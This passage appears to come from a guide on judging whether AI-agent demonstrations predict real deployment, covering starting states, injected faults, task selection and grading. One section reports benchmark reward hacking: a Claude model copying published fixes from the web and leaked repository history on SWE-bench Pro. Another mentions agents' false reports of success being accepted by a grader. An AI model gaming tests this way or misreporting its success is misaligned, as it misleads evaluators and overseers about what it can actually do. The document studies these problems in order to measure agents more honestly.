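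The effect depended on how the agent saw the page. When the model Qwen-3 VL 8B used screenshots with labeled page elements, it succeeded on between 2.6% and 21.4% of test tasks, depending on the version. When it read the page's underlying code, its success rate ranged only from 20.4% to 27.8%. People succeeded on 97.1% of tasks in every version, so the older designs didn't make the tasks impossible.

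Training on only one version made Qwen-3 4B, a text-reading agent, less adaptable. After training on the oldest version, it succeeded on 23.0% of tasks on that version and 9.7% on the fifth, the most typical of current design. After training on the first five versions, it succeeded on 29.7% of tasks on the unseen sixth version and 30.4% to 31.7% on the others.

These models are small and have low success rates, and the versions differ more than a website usually changes in a year, so the 18.8-point range should not be used to predict how a current commercial agent would perform. It does show that a demonstration on one version can be a poor guide to performance on another, particularly for an agent that works from screenshots. If the refund agent looks up parcels on a courier's website, the presenter should record the date of the demonstration and keep a copy of the pages the agent used.

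An application can also be in an unusual state when the agent opens it. *WorldGUI* (2025) tested agents on desktop tasks from the default starting point and from starting points changed by earlier actions, such as completing part of the work. Agents performed much worse from the changed starting points.

### A starting state that contained the answer

Data that are too recent can be as misleading as data that are too old. SWE-bench, which grades code changes by running tests, takes its tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed. Each task comes with a copy of the project from before the fix, but in some copies the stored history of changes continued past that date and included the fix.

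In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how the coding-tool company Cursor measured the effect of such leaks on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. A separate agent examined 731 runs by the model Claude Opus 4.8. In 57% of them, the model had found the published fix on the web, and in 9% it had searched the stored history for the later change. Cursor then removed the history and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

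The test removed both sources of answers at once, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from the history alone. The web was probably the larger source, since the model used it much more often. Some of the fall may also have come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions. A leak in a test environment can evidently have little effect on scores until a model exploits it. Jain adds that SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history, and that Cursor's copies predated the fix.

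Installed software can give away an answer too. One task concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq on its machine, but that copy already included the fix. The agent concluded that someone had solved the problem and searched for the solution.

The shop owner could create the same leak by testing the agent on last month's requests with today's database. The order record would already show what an employee had refunded, and the agent could copy the sum. The agent might also correctly refuse to pay a second time, and the success check would wrongly count the refusal as a failure. The age A(t) is negative here because the data are newer than the request. To replay old requests fairly, the owner needs the records as they stood when each request arrived.

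### Meta's smart glasses in rehearsal and on stage

Two live demonstrations of Meta's new smart glasses failed at its Connect conference in September 2025. *Mark Zuckerberg blames bad Wi-Fi after the live demo* (Lutz, 2025) reports the first explanation, which the company's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, later corrected.

In one demonstration, the chef Jack Mancuso asked the glasses' Live AI feature, which responds to what the wearer sees, how to start making a sauce. It kept replying that he had already combined the base ingredients. According to UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage*, Bosworth said that the venue's loudspeakers had broadcast Mancuso's command, which started Live AI on every pair of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses in the building. Meta had sent the building's Live AI traffic to a development server to keep the demonstration separate from ordinary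 users, so all the glasses connected to that server and overloaded it.

Engadget's *Meta CTO explains the cause of its embarrassing smart glasses demo failures* reports that the rehearsal had gone well because fewer people were wearing the glasses. The command, the glasses and the server could all have been the same in rehearsal and on stage, but the load from other users was different, and the team's own precaution had concentrated that load on one machine.

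UploadVR points out that an overloaded server doesn't explain why the AI kept repeating a wrong answer. It suggests that the server might have returned cached replies from a rehearsal, or that Meta had partly faked the demonstration. Neither suggestion has been confirmed.

In the other demonstration, Zuckerberg tried and failed four times to answer a video call from Bosworth. Bosworth said that the display had gone to sleep just as the first call arrived, triggering a software fault that blocked that call and later ones. Meta had tested video calls "a hundred times" without seeing the fault. A fault that depends on such precise timing can easily escape a hundred tests, so this failure needn't reflect any lasting difference between the rehearsal and the live demonstration.

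Bosworth also argued that live demonstrations don't represent ordinary use, because customers are rarely in a room with 2,500 or 3,000 radios operating at once. In that respect the demonstration was probably harder than deployment, so its failure is weak evidence against the glasses. Success in an empty hall would also have been weak evidence that they work in a crowd.

### When a warm start is fair

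A warm start is fair if deployment will be warm in the same way. If the shop's software renews the agent's login automatically, the presenter should demonstrate a logged-in agent. If the shop's engineers will install everything beforehand, making the agent do it in the demonstration would test a skill the shop doesn't need. Cached instructions are fair for a shop that receives a request every two minutes, but less fair for one that receives a request every 43 minutes.

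One useful test of the starting state is whether the presenter could have prepared it without knowing which requests were coming. Logging in and loading the refund policy pass, but stored answers to the demonstrated requests and notes the agent made while rehearsing them fail. *Agentic Plan Caching* suggests filling the plan cache with sample tasks before deployment. A demonstration could fairly do the same if the demonstrated requests were not among the samples.

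### Running each task from three states

The owner can measure the effect of the starting state with the requests she has already sampled:

1. Prepare a cold state by restarting the agent with empty caches, no logins and no memory.
2. Prepare a warm state by logging in, loading the policies and running a few unrelated requests.
3. Prepare a used state by letting the agent handle a normal day's requests in a test copy of the shop's systems, and leave everything as it is afterwards.
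4. Save a copy of each state, and start every run from a new copy of it.
5. Run every request from all three states, with the usual number of other requests in progress.
6. Record the age of each data source at the start of each run, and whether the records the agent read were current.
7. Report the success rate, the average delay and the delay at the slow end for each state.

Restoring a saved copy doesn't reset the caches on a model provider's computers. *Don't Break the Cache* left more than 24 hours between test conditions so that old entries would expire, and Khailo began each test with unique text so that no earlier entry would match. Some other parts of the state can't be reset. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) notes that a full reset of a phone takes several minutes and doesn't remove a post on social media. The owner can only record the state of such parts.

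Suppose 100 requests give the following results. The last column is her estimate of how often the deployed agent will start from each state.

| State | Success rate | Average delay | 95th percentile of delay | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 80% | 40 s | 90 s | 5% |
| Warm | 86% | 12 s | 20 s | 25% |
| Used | 78% | 16 s | 45 s | 70% |

The 95th percentile is the delay that 95% of runs stay within. A presenter who shows only warm runs would report 86% success and an average delay of 12 seconds. Weighting each starting state by its share in deployment gives a success rate of about 80% and an average delay of about 16 seconds. The total variation distance between the starting states in the demonstration and those in deployment is 0.75, but the success rate falls by only 6 points because the agent succeeds almost as often from the other states.

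The slowest replies matter because an average can hide long waits. If 90 replies take 5 seconds and 10 take a minute, the average is 10.5 seconds, which matches none of the actual waits. Agents that work in several steps are especially likely to run into a long delay. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of one, about 40% of tasks will include at least one.

To find the overall 95th percentile, the owner has to combine the individual runs, weight them by the shares in deployment and find the delay that 95% of the total weight stays within. She can't get it by averaging the three percentiles in the table. She also needs more than 20 runs, because with 20 the result depends almost entirely on the slowest one or two. A silence like Dottie's at the Dots launch could determine the result or not appear in the runs.

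## Absent, staged and natural failures

An agent that starts from a well-prepared state can still run into a fault halfway through a task. Suppose the refund agent has found the order and worked out the sum when the payment service stops responding. In a demonstration, this may never happen, or may happen only because the presenter arranged it. In the shop, it will happen without anyone planning it.

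### Six properties of a failure

To judge whether a demonstrated timeout resembles the failures in her shop, the shop owner needs to know how often and when in the task it occurs, how long it lasts, whether the agent can see it and whether trying again helps. The table compares three invented faults.

| Property | Staged timeout | Lost confirmation | Incomplete record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Payment service doesn't answer | Payment service pays, but its reply never arrives | Order record arrives without its last item |
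| Rate | Once, in a run the presenter chose | 1 in 100 requests | 1 in 50 requests |
| Timing | Before the payment | After the payment | Before the agent works out the sum |
| Duration | One call | One call | Until someone repairs the record |
| Visibility | Error message | The same error message | None |
| Effect of a retry | Completes the refund | May pay the customer twice | Returns the same incomplete record |

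The agent gets the same message after the staged timeout and after the lost confirmation. Retrying is right after the timeout but costs the shop money after the lost confirmation. The incomplete record causes no error, so a run that includes one looks faultless in the agent's log. An entry of "none observed" in the presenter's record therefore rules out only the faults that somebody could have seen.

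How long a failure lasts determines which remedies work. An agent that tries three times within five seconds will get past a fault that lasts one second but not an outage that lasts an hour. To handle the outage, it has to tell the customer that the refund will be late and return to the task once service is restored.

### What a faultless series shows

Suppose 2% of the refund agent's tool calls meet a fault and a typical request takes 12 calls. If faults occur independently of one another, the chance that a run meets at least one is

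1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%

About four of the presenter's 20 runs should then include a fault. The chance that all 240 calls succeed is 0.98²⁴⁰, or about 0.8%, so if the presenter reports 20 faultless runs, the tools were probably shielded from ordinary faults. For example, they may have been local copies that cannot fail, or the presenter's team may have been the only user of the payment provider's test service.

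The result depends on the 2% fault rate, which the owner should take from her own logs. If the rate were above about 1.2% per call, 240 calls in a row without a fault would happen less than 5% of the time. At 0.2%, such a run would happen more often than not, so the presenter's clean series would need no special explanation.

It also depends on faults being independent, and real faults often come in bursts. Suppose the shop's systems work perfectly 98% of the time and are down for the rest, in outages of several hours. The average fault rate is still 2% per call, but only slightly more than 2% of runs hit a fault. Twenty runs held within one hour would all be fault-free well over 90% of the time. The owner can check for bursts by looking at the fault times in her logs.

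Automatic retries can also hide faults, because many programs repeat a failed call before reporting a failure to the agent. With one automatic retry and independent faults, only 0.02², or 0.04%, of calls would return a fault to the agent, and 20 runs would show none about 91% of the time. Retries are fair in a demonstration if the live system has them too, so the presenter should say whether the count of faults includes those the software handled.

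### How an injector wraps tool calls

Natural faults are an inefficient way to test an agent. At the rates above, 78% of runs contain none, and a particular rare fault might not appear in hundreds of runs. Testers therefore use an injector, a piece of software that sits between the agent and its tools:

1. The tester replaces each tool with a wrapper that has the same name and takes the same inputs.
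2. When the agent calls the wrapper, the wrapper decides whether to cause a fault, either at random with a set probability or by a rule such as "on the third call".
3. If there is to be no fault, the wrapper passes the call to the real tool and returns the reply unchanged.
4. Otherwise it either returns an error without running the tool, or runs the tool and then delays, alters or withholds the reply.
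5. The wrapper writes the type of fault and the affected call to a log that the agent cannot read.
6. After the run, the tester confirms that the fault took effect and compares the result with a fault-free run of the same request.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, used an injector of this kind on five multi-agent applications. They caused ten types of fault, including slow tools, corrupted replies and messages sent to the wrong agent. They checked all 250 faulty runs for the expected sign, such as at least three identical calls when the fault was meant to cause a loop.

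Ordinary variation between runs can hide an injected fault. When Zhang and colleagues delayed messages between agents by about 15 seconds, the affected steps took from 3 seconds less to 26 seconds more than in the fault-free runs, because the receiving agents' working time varied so much. The same delay on a tool call was easy to see, with a median increase of 15.0 seconds.

The choice in the fourth step determines which mistakes the test can find. If the wrapper reports a timeout without running the payment tool, no money has moved, so retrying is always safe. To reproduce a lost confirmation, the wrapper has to make the payment and then withhold the reply.

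### How well agents cope with injected faults

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, lists eight types of fault for agents that use tools. The right-hand column applies them to the refund shop.

| Category | Fault | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Temporary timeout | The payment service fails to answer once |
| Network | Connection reset | The link to the order database drops during a lookup |
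| Request limit | Soft limit | The courier's service refuses further requests for a minute |
| Request limit | Hard limit | The courier suspends the shop's account |
| Data | Partial response | The order record arrives without its last item |
| Data | Changed format | The field "refund_amount" becomes "refundAmount" |
| Data | Stale data | A delivered parcel still appears as in transit |
| Data | Empty response | A search finds no order although one exists |

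Gupta tested agents on 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online retail. The agents used either ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, or Reflexion, which also has the agent reflect on its failures. With the injector configured to disturb 17.5% of calls, the medium setting, the success rate fell by 7.5 percentage points for ReAct and 10 for Reflexion. ReAct recovered from 38 of the 47 visible faults it encountered, and Reflexion from 35 of 52.

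A further experiment compared different types of fault, with 80 runs for each. The agents succeeded in 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with partial responses, 75 with request limits and 77 with a mixture. Gupta concludes that request limits do the most harm, and observed agents giving up on a task after hitting a limit when they could have waited. But only one run failed with timeouts and five with request limits, and six failures would split at least this unevenly about a fifth of the time if the two faults were equally harmful. The 80 runs also cover only 20 different tasks, and the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are about two years old. The results are better evidence of a high success rate with every type of fault than of which type does the most harm.

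A larger test with newer models gave a similar result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The test used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. It left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them.

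The injector disturbed each call with probability 0.2. The researchers divided each model's success rate with faults by its rate without them and capped the result at 1. A model that fell from 72% to 70%, for example, would score 0.97. Most models scored close to 1 on both benchmarks.

These scores look less impressive once we work out how many faults reached the agent. In the published pseudocode, the wrapper itself tries to recover up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a fault only if all three attempts fail, which happens on

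0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 2%

of calls. Suppose a model failed every task in which it saw a fault. It would still score about 0.90 on tasks with five calls and 0.78 on tasks with 12, if the faults struck at random. The scale therefore has much less room for bad results than a fault probability of 0.2 suggests.

The injected faults were also mostly easy to notice. Timeouts, server errors, request limits and network errors made up 90% of them. Incomplete, malformed and empty replies made up the other 10%, so they reached the agent on about 0.2% of calls. The wrapper's pauses between attempts added up to 0.6 seconds at most, while a real timeout might take half a minute. The near-ceiling scores are reasonable evidence that recent models can handle an occasional, clearly reported error, but much weaker evidence that a model would notice a missing item in an order.

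Rabanser and colleagues also changed the format of the tools' data while keeping its meaning. In τ-bench, "flight_number" became "flightNumber", 14:00 became 2:00 PM, and the reply arrived inside an extra layer of structure. Most models again scored near the ceiling, whereas rewording the request separated the models much more clearly. For the refund shop, this suggests that a payment provider could rename a field without doing much harm. The result doesn't cover a switch from euros to cents, which would change what the number means. The researchers caution that their changes cover only some of those that agents meet in practice.

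An agent can make costly mistakes even when all its tools work. In a safety analysis of τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. An agent may pass every fault test in a demonstration without being checked for this problem.

### Retrying an action that has already happened

In the pseudocode published by Gupta and by Rabanser and colleagues, the wrapper returns a timeout without running the tool, so neither test can catch a double payment after a lost confirmation.

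In November 2026, Xu tested this situation in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*. Xu interrupted actions such as adding an alert, updating a ticket and moving a case from one status to another at chosen moments, such as just after an action had taken effect but before the software had recorded it. Xu replayed the same recorded model replies in every trial, so the results concern the software around a model rather than the model's judgement.

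The simpler set-ups repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials in which the software crashed after the action or received the same request twice. In later trials, where the reply to an action was lost or late, they repeated the action in 66 of 100. The full set-up never repeated the action in either group of trials.

The 66% reflects the mix of actions in the test, so it is not a general rate at which agents repeat actions. The simpler set-ups repeated every alert and every ticket update but no status change, because the receiving system rejected attempts to move a case that had already moved. A refund could be repeated if the payment service accepts every valid request, but not if the service first checks whether the order has already been refunded.

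The full set-up gives each action a fixed identifier, which the receiving system stores. A second request with the same identifier has no further effect, a property engineers call idempotency. After an interruption, the software also checks with the receiving system whether the action took place. When Xu switched off this check, there were still no duplicates, but on the Linux machine the software could not determine the outcome in any of the 100 trials with a lost or late reply. In the shop, the customer would get her money once, but the agent would not be able to tell her whether it had been sent.

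The full set-up, with these safeguards, completed about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when Xu caused errors in saving the evidence that an action had finished. All the trials used 24 constructed cases on single machines, so the exact figures may not carry over to a large live service.

The owner can ask for a simple version of this test. The presenter lets a refund go through, withholds the confirmation from the agent and waits for it to finish. The owner then checks the payment provider's record for a second refund, because the agent won't report one it doesn't know about.

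### Demonstrations of agents that diagnose incidents

In some demonstrations, the task is to diagnose a staged failure. The presenter breaks one thing in a healthy computer system, an alarm goes off, and the agent looks for the cause.

*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) acknowledges that injected faults tend to have a single cause and occur in controlled settings, whereas failures in live systems often have several causes at once, come and go, or build up over a long time. Its test systems have around a dozen services, while live systems can have hundreds or thousands.

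Even a single cause can be hard to find. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) injected 754 faults of 57 types into two test systems and confirmed on the running system that each had taken effect. The agents received lists of possible components and fault types. The best of 11 models named the right component and fault type in 78% of cases on one system and 68% on the other, and the averages were 59% and 49%. The fault types came from official documentation, developer forums and earlier research, sources that can show which faults are plausible but not how often each occurs.

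Wang, Yu and colleagues point out that the same injected fault can also produce different incidents, because its severity, duration and reach depend on what else the system is doing at the time. They therefore saved a snapshot of each incident so that every agent investigated the same one. In a live demonstration, two agents diagnosing the same fault may face incidents of different difficulty.

The presenter's choice of fault can matter more than the choice of agent. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) injected faults into data pipelines, which turn raw records into reports. In one example, the exchange rates are a day old, so a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, with no error message. They counted a diagnosis as supported if it was correct and the agent had inspected at least half of the relevant evidence.

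GPT-5.6-Sol, the best model tested, gave a supported diagnosis in every case of duplicated records or an off-by-one date filter, but in only 15% of cases with missing values and 8% of cases with a renamed column. These figures come from 128 runs across nine injector settings, so each is imprecise, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. A presenter who had rehearsed with several faults could make the same agent look nearly perfect or nearly useless by choosing which fault to show.

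Error messages can reveal the cause of a failure. For example, a message that names the broken column lets an agent identify the cause without investigating, and the audience may not notice. In a small experiment with GPT-5 mini, Kwok and colleagues hid the detailed logs and replaced the description of the symptom with a general category. Correct diagnoses fell from 35% to 10% of 20 runs. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, GPT-5 reached the right diagnosis without gathering complete evidence in about three out of ten cases.

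A vague answer can also be mistaken for a good one. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes a model that attributed a failed file upload to a "backend service, API, or database" issue. The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The answer still scored well on automatic measures that count shared words, because it correctly repeated the symptom. The presenter should write down the exact cause before the run and count an answer as a success only if it matches that cause.

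The audience of a fault demonstration knows that something is broken, and the agent's instructions usually imply it. Zhang and colleagues' data set includes 25 runs without a fault. A demonstration should also include such runs, to show whether the agent reports a fault when there is none.

### Injected and natural incidents compared

Kwok and colleagues measured how far their injected faults were from natural ones. Their natural cases were faulty database queries that real users had reported. In one, the user wanted cards that met three of four criteria, but the query required all four. The researchers placed each query in an otherwise healthy dataset, so the faults were natural in origin but occurred alone and in clean surroundings, as staged faults do.

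The total variation distance between the injected and natural faults was 1.0, the maximum, when they were compared by fault family. Nearly all the natural cases were queries that ran without error but answered the wrong question, while the injected faults included missing values, renamed columns and duplicated records. The distance was 0.67 when they were compared by type of symptom, either an explicit error or a silently wrong result.

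In the original comparison, two of the three models did better on the natural cases, which a buyer might expect to be harder. The researchers later repeated the comparison with 40 natural incidents and three newer models.

| Model | Natural incidents in the set | Correct on injected faults | Correct on natural incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 19% | 45% |
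| GPT-4o mini | 10 | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 40 | 69% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40 | 41% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 40 | 20% | 0% |

The original set has only 10 incidents, and each model attempted each one twice, so GPT-5's 70% is 14 of 20 runs. The later set is larger, but its results are mixed. GPT-5.6-Sol was right in 38 of the 39 runs it completed, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was right in two of 40 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. The injected faults also came from a wider range of systems than the natural incidents did, so the systems may explain some of the difference.

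How the researchers built the natural cases probably explains part of this pattern. The fault was always in the report that contained the user's query, and only the user's complaint stated what that report should have shown. In the original set, the agents read the complaint every time, whereas with comparable injected faults they read such complaints in at most 3.5% of runs. A model can solve nearly every case by comparing the complaint with the query, but will fail nearly every case if it habitually looks for the fault in the underlying data. The wrong answers in the original set placed the fault in the source data or elsewhere off the correct path, but Kwok and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the 40 incidents.

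The distance of 1.0 thus correctly indicated that the samples differed, but it was no use for predicting the direction or size of the change. The ranking of the models, however, was the same for injected and natural faults in both comparisons, although three models would keep their order by chance one time in six.

### Choosing faults from incident records

A natural failure on stage rarely comes with enough information to reproduce it. In 2026, a humanoid robot with a Qualcomm AI chip collapsed during a presentation at Computex in Taipei. NDTV (2026) describes a face-first fall, but also reports Qualcomm's account that a brief communication glitch triggered a controlled shutdown and the robot lowered itself to its knees as designed. The safety response may have worked even though the demonstration failed, but nobody outside the company can tell how often such glitches occur or whether wireless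 congestion in the hall contributed. TechSpot's *Qualcomm's humanoid robot demo went hilariously wrong* (2026) notes that video of the collapse seems to have appeared online only later, so press reports undercount failures on stage as well.

The shop's own records are a better source. The owner can use them as follows:

1. Choose a period long enough to include a busy season, and collect error logs, payment records, customer complaints and staff notes.
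2. Describe every fault by its type, rate, timing, duration, visibility and response to a retry, and write "unknown" where the records don't show it.
3. Count the requests each fault affected, as well as the number of incidents, because one outage may affect hundreds of requests.
4. Draw some of the faults at random, in proportion to the requests they affected.
5. Add rare faults that could be expensive, and keep their results separate from those of the random draw.
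6. Reproduce each fault with the injector, including its duration and any other fault that occurred with it.
7. Check that the agent receives the same messages and delays as in the original incident.
8. Mix in fault-free runs, and don't tell the people who grade the results which runs are which.

Error logs alone would miss the silent faults in the first step. An order record with a missing item produces no error, but the customer may complain that the refund is too small, and the payment records will show the corrected amount.

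The owner should be careful about leaving the second step to a language model. Zhang and colleagues gave models the records of faulty runs and asked which of ten fault types had occurred. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model in that test, was right 24.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The models saw only one run at a time, so a person who can compare many runs and call the payment provider has a considerable advantage.

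The size of a reproduced fault matters in the sixth step. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which compares ways of injecting defects into the cloud software OpenStack, warns that a broader change isn't necessarily a better test. A change that prevents a service from starting exercises different behaviour from a small defect that lets the service run and spread inconsistent data. The shop may lose more money through a service that stays up and returns old balances than through a payment outage, even though a demonstrator may prefer to stage the outage because everyone can see its effect.

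Suppose the owner examines the same 400 logged requests and finds that 86 of them, about 22%, had at least one fault. This is what we would expect if each request made 12 independent calls and each call had a 2% chance of a fault. The presenter has staged five faults, all timeouts before the payment.

| Fault | Logged requests affected | Share of affected requests | Share of staged faults |
|---|---|---|---|
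| Service unavailable or too slow, nothing paid | 52 | 60% | 100% |
| Request limit reached | 13 | 15% | 0% |
| Incomplete or outdated record | 17 | 20% | 0% |
| Payment made, confirmation lost | 4 | 5% | 0% |

Among requests that met a fault, the total variation distance is 0.40. The presenter has matched the most common fault but left out the two most likely to cause the wrong sum to be sent. The staged faults probably also differ from the logged ones in duration and timing, which these four categories don't measure.

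The Good–Turing estimate applies to faults as well as requests, but only if the owner counts each outage as one event. Otherwise a single outage would look like hundreds of independent observations of the same kind of fault.

### What injection can show when the faults don't match

A staged fault can reveal a defect regardless of how often that fault occurs in deployment. If the agent pays twice after one lost confirmation, the owner knows the safeguards are inadequate and can have them repaired without knowing how often confirmations are lost.

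Injection can also isolate the effect of a fault, because the tester can run the same request with and without it. Natural incidents don't allow this comparison. Requests that meet a fault during a holiday sale are probably harder in other ways, so a low success rate among them would not show how much harm the fault itself did. The paired method for prepared and untouched inputs works here unchanged. Xu's experiment similarly used pairs to compare safeguards, and a shop could use them to compare two payment providers or two sets of instructions for the agent.

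Injection helps most with rare faults. A lost confirmation affected four of the 400 logged requests, or 1%. Twenty ordinary runs would have only about an 18% chance of including one, and even then the owner would have a single example. Staging the fault in 30 runs would give her 30 examples. If the agent paid twice in six of them, or 20%, and the shop receives 1,000 requests a month, she could expect about 10 lost confirmations and two double payments a month.

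If the agent never paid twice in the 30 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 10% (the upper 95% confidence limit), or one double payment a month. We get the frequency of faults from the records and use the injector only to measure how the agent responds, so the staged faults don't need to occur in the same proportions as the natural ones, but they do need to look the same to the agent. The agent may respond differently if the staged error arrives after one second and the real one after a minute, by which time the customer has written again to ask where her money is.

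## Which requests are chosen and how they are worded

Even when a demonstration has realistic inputs, starting states and faults, the presenter decides which requests the agent gets. For each request, the presenter chooses the kind of task, the information included, and the wording. The invented messages below start from one request and change one of these three at a time.

| Message to the refund agent | What changed |
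|---|---|
| "Please refund order 4417. The jug arrived cracked." | Nothing: this is the presenter's request |
| "Please refund order 4417. The jug arrived cracked, and I've asked my bank to reverse the charge." | Kind of task: it is now a disputed charge |
| "Please refund the jug." | Information: no order number and no reason |
| "hi, jug from 4417 turned up cracked, can i get my money back" | Wording only |

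The shop owner needs to know which of the three lowers the agent's success rate, because each needs a different fix. For example, a required field on the web form can make customers include their order numbers, but it won't help an agent that misreads informal English.

The four kinds of request in her log mix the first two choices, because "unclear request" describes missing information rather than a task. She can separate the two by looking up what each unclear request turned out to be, such as a simple refund, and recording the missing facts under a separate heading.

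### Labelling both samples with one scheme

The owner can measure all three choices in the same way. She writes a definition and an example for each label, then applies the labels to both samples, again without seeing which sample a request came from. A language model can do most of the labeling if people check it. Two people independently label the same random selection of requests and settle their disagreements, and the owner compares the model's labels with the agreed ones. She should make this comparison separately for each sample, because a model may label polished requests more accurately than hurried ones.

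The percentage of labels on which two people agree can be misleading. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, had pairs of people label requests to coding agents as formal or casual. On problems from benchmarks, they agreed 88% of the time. But nearly all these problems were formal, so two people who labelled almost everything "formal" without reading it would also have agreed most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

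κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was only 0.15 here, which implies chance agreement of about 86%. On real users' requests, observed agreement was lower (82%) but kappa was higher (0.48), so those labels carried more information.

Labelling errors usually make two samples look more alike. Suppose 30% of the shop's requests lack an order number and none of the presenter's do. The labelling model detects 90% of the missing numbers but also wrongly flags 5% of complete requests. It then flags 30.5% of the shop's requests (0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 5%) and 5% of the presenter's, so the measured difference is 25.5 points instead of 30. The measured difference could also be too large if the model's error rates differed between the two samples.

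### Different work under the same label

A label such as "bug fix" or "changed order" can cover very different work. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) described 2,487 tasks from five coding-agent benchmarks by three properties of each task's reference solution: how widely it spreads across the project's directories, what share of the changed lines are additions, and how central the affected code is. Centrality combines the code's links to other parts of the project, how often programmers have recently changed it, and its complexity.

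Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three properties, even when most of their tasks had the same label. For example, FeatBench and FeatureBench both test how well agents implement features, but FeatBench uses changes to existing functions, while FeatureBench removes at least 100 lines of working code and the agent has to restore the lost functionality. The method counted differences as small as a fifth of a standard deviation, so some of the benchmarks may be more similar in practice than this result suggests.

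Across six agent configurations, the tasks that agents solved tended to involve less central code and changes that were less spread out. A presenter who shows only bugs confined to a peripheral part of a project can truthfully describe the tasks as real bug fixes and still give the agent an advantage.

Shayanfar and colleagues advise teams to compare a benchmark's tasks with changes they have already completed. The shop owner could do the same with closed tickets by counting the orders, payments and policy rules that each refund involved. An order in which the customer swapped one mug for another is much simpler than one with three changes and a voucher.

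The kind of task can also affect how two models compare. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports nearly equal scores for GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, at 74.1% and 73.8%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which also tests command-line work, they score 57.9% and 19.1%. A buyer who saw only tasks like DeepSWE's would have little reason to prefer either model.

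### Web agents on easy tasks

The choice of tasks once made web agents, which operate websites for a user, look much better than they were. By early 2025, OpenAI and the developers of Browser Use had reported success rates close to 90% on a benchmark called WebVoyager. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that the benchmark's tasks covered only 15 websites. A language model had generated many of them from a smaller set of examples, and they tended to be simple.

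To show how simple WebVoyager's tasks are, researchers built an agent that could only search Google and open one of the results to look for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 tasks.

They then assembled Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 websites. They began with 650 tasks chosen at random from Mind2Web, an older collection written by crowdworkers, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated solutions. The final set has 167 of the original tasks, 24 rewritten ones, 34 from a related benchmark and 75 new ones on popular websites. The simple search agent solved only 22% of a sample of the final set.

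People graded the results of six agents on the new tasks. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% and Browser Use on 30.0%. The choice of tasks explains only part of the drop from nearly 90%, because WebVoyager's automatic grader often accepted an agent's false report of success, and Xue and colleagues told the agents not to use Google Search.

A comparison within Online-Mind2Web avoids both problems. The researchers called a task easy if a person needed at most five steps and hard if it took 11 or more. According to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 succeeded on 90.4% of easy tasks, 49.0% of medium ones and 32.4% of hard ones, or 56.3% overall. A presenter who showed only easy tasks would have reported a success rate 34 points above the overall rate, for the same agent with the same graders.

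Agents have since learned to complete nearly all of this benchmark's tasks. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* lists a top human-graded score of 97.7% in August 2026, for an agent from the company Hark. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* breaks that score down into 100% on easy tasks, 95% on medium and 100% on hard, so showing only the easy tasks would now raise the score by about two points.

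Scores from different graders still aren't directly comparable. In Steel.dev's list, Yutori's agent Navigator scored 78.7% with human graders and 64.7% with the benchmark's automatic grader. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a score of 92.8% for the model, but Steel.dev notes that the underlying data aren't public. The near-perfect scores also apply to a filtered set of tasks. Xue and colleagues removed ambiguous requests and websites with strong protection against bots, both of which a deployed agent will meet.

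### Devin and the freelance job

In March 2024, the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, a coding agent that it called the first AI software engineer. One of its videos showed Devin working on a real job that Cognition had chosen from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The job involved running an existing computer-vision model that detects road damage. Carl Brown, a software developer who analysed the video, objected that the customer had asked for instructions for running the model on a cloud server and that Devin had produced something else. The presenter's version of the request differed from the customer's, and so did the check for success.

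The research company Answer.AI later tried Devin for about a month on tasks from its own work. In January 2025, it reported that of 20 tasks, three succeeded, 14 failed and three were inconclusive, and its staff could not find a pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed. Three clear successes in 20 would be compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 38% if the tasks had been a random sample, but Answer.AI's staff had also chosen what to try. The trial is still a better guide than the video to what a similar team could have expected at the time, because the people choosing the tasks wanted the work done.

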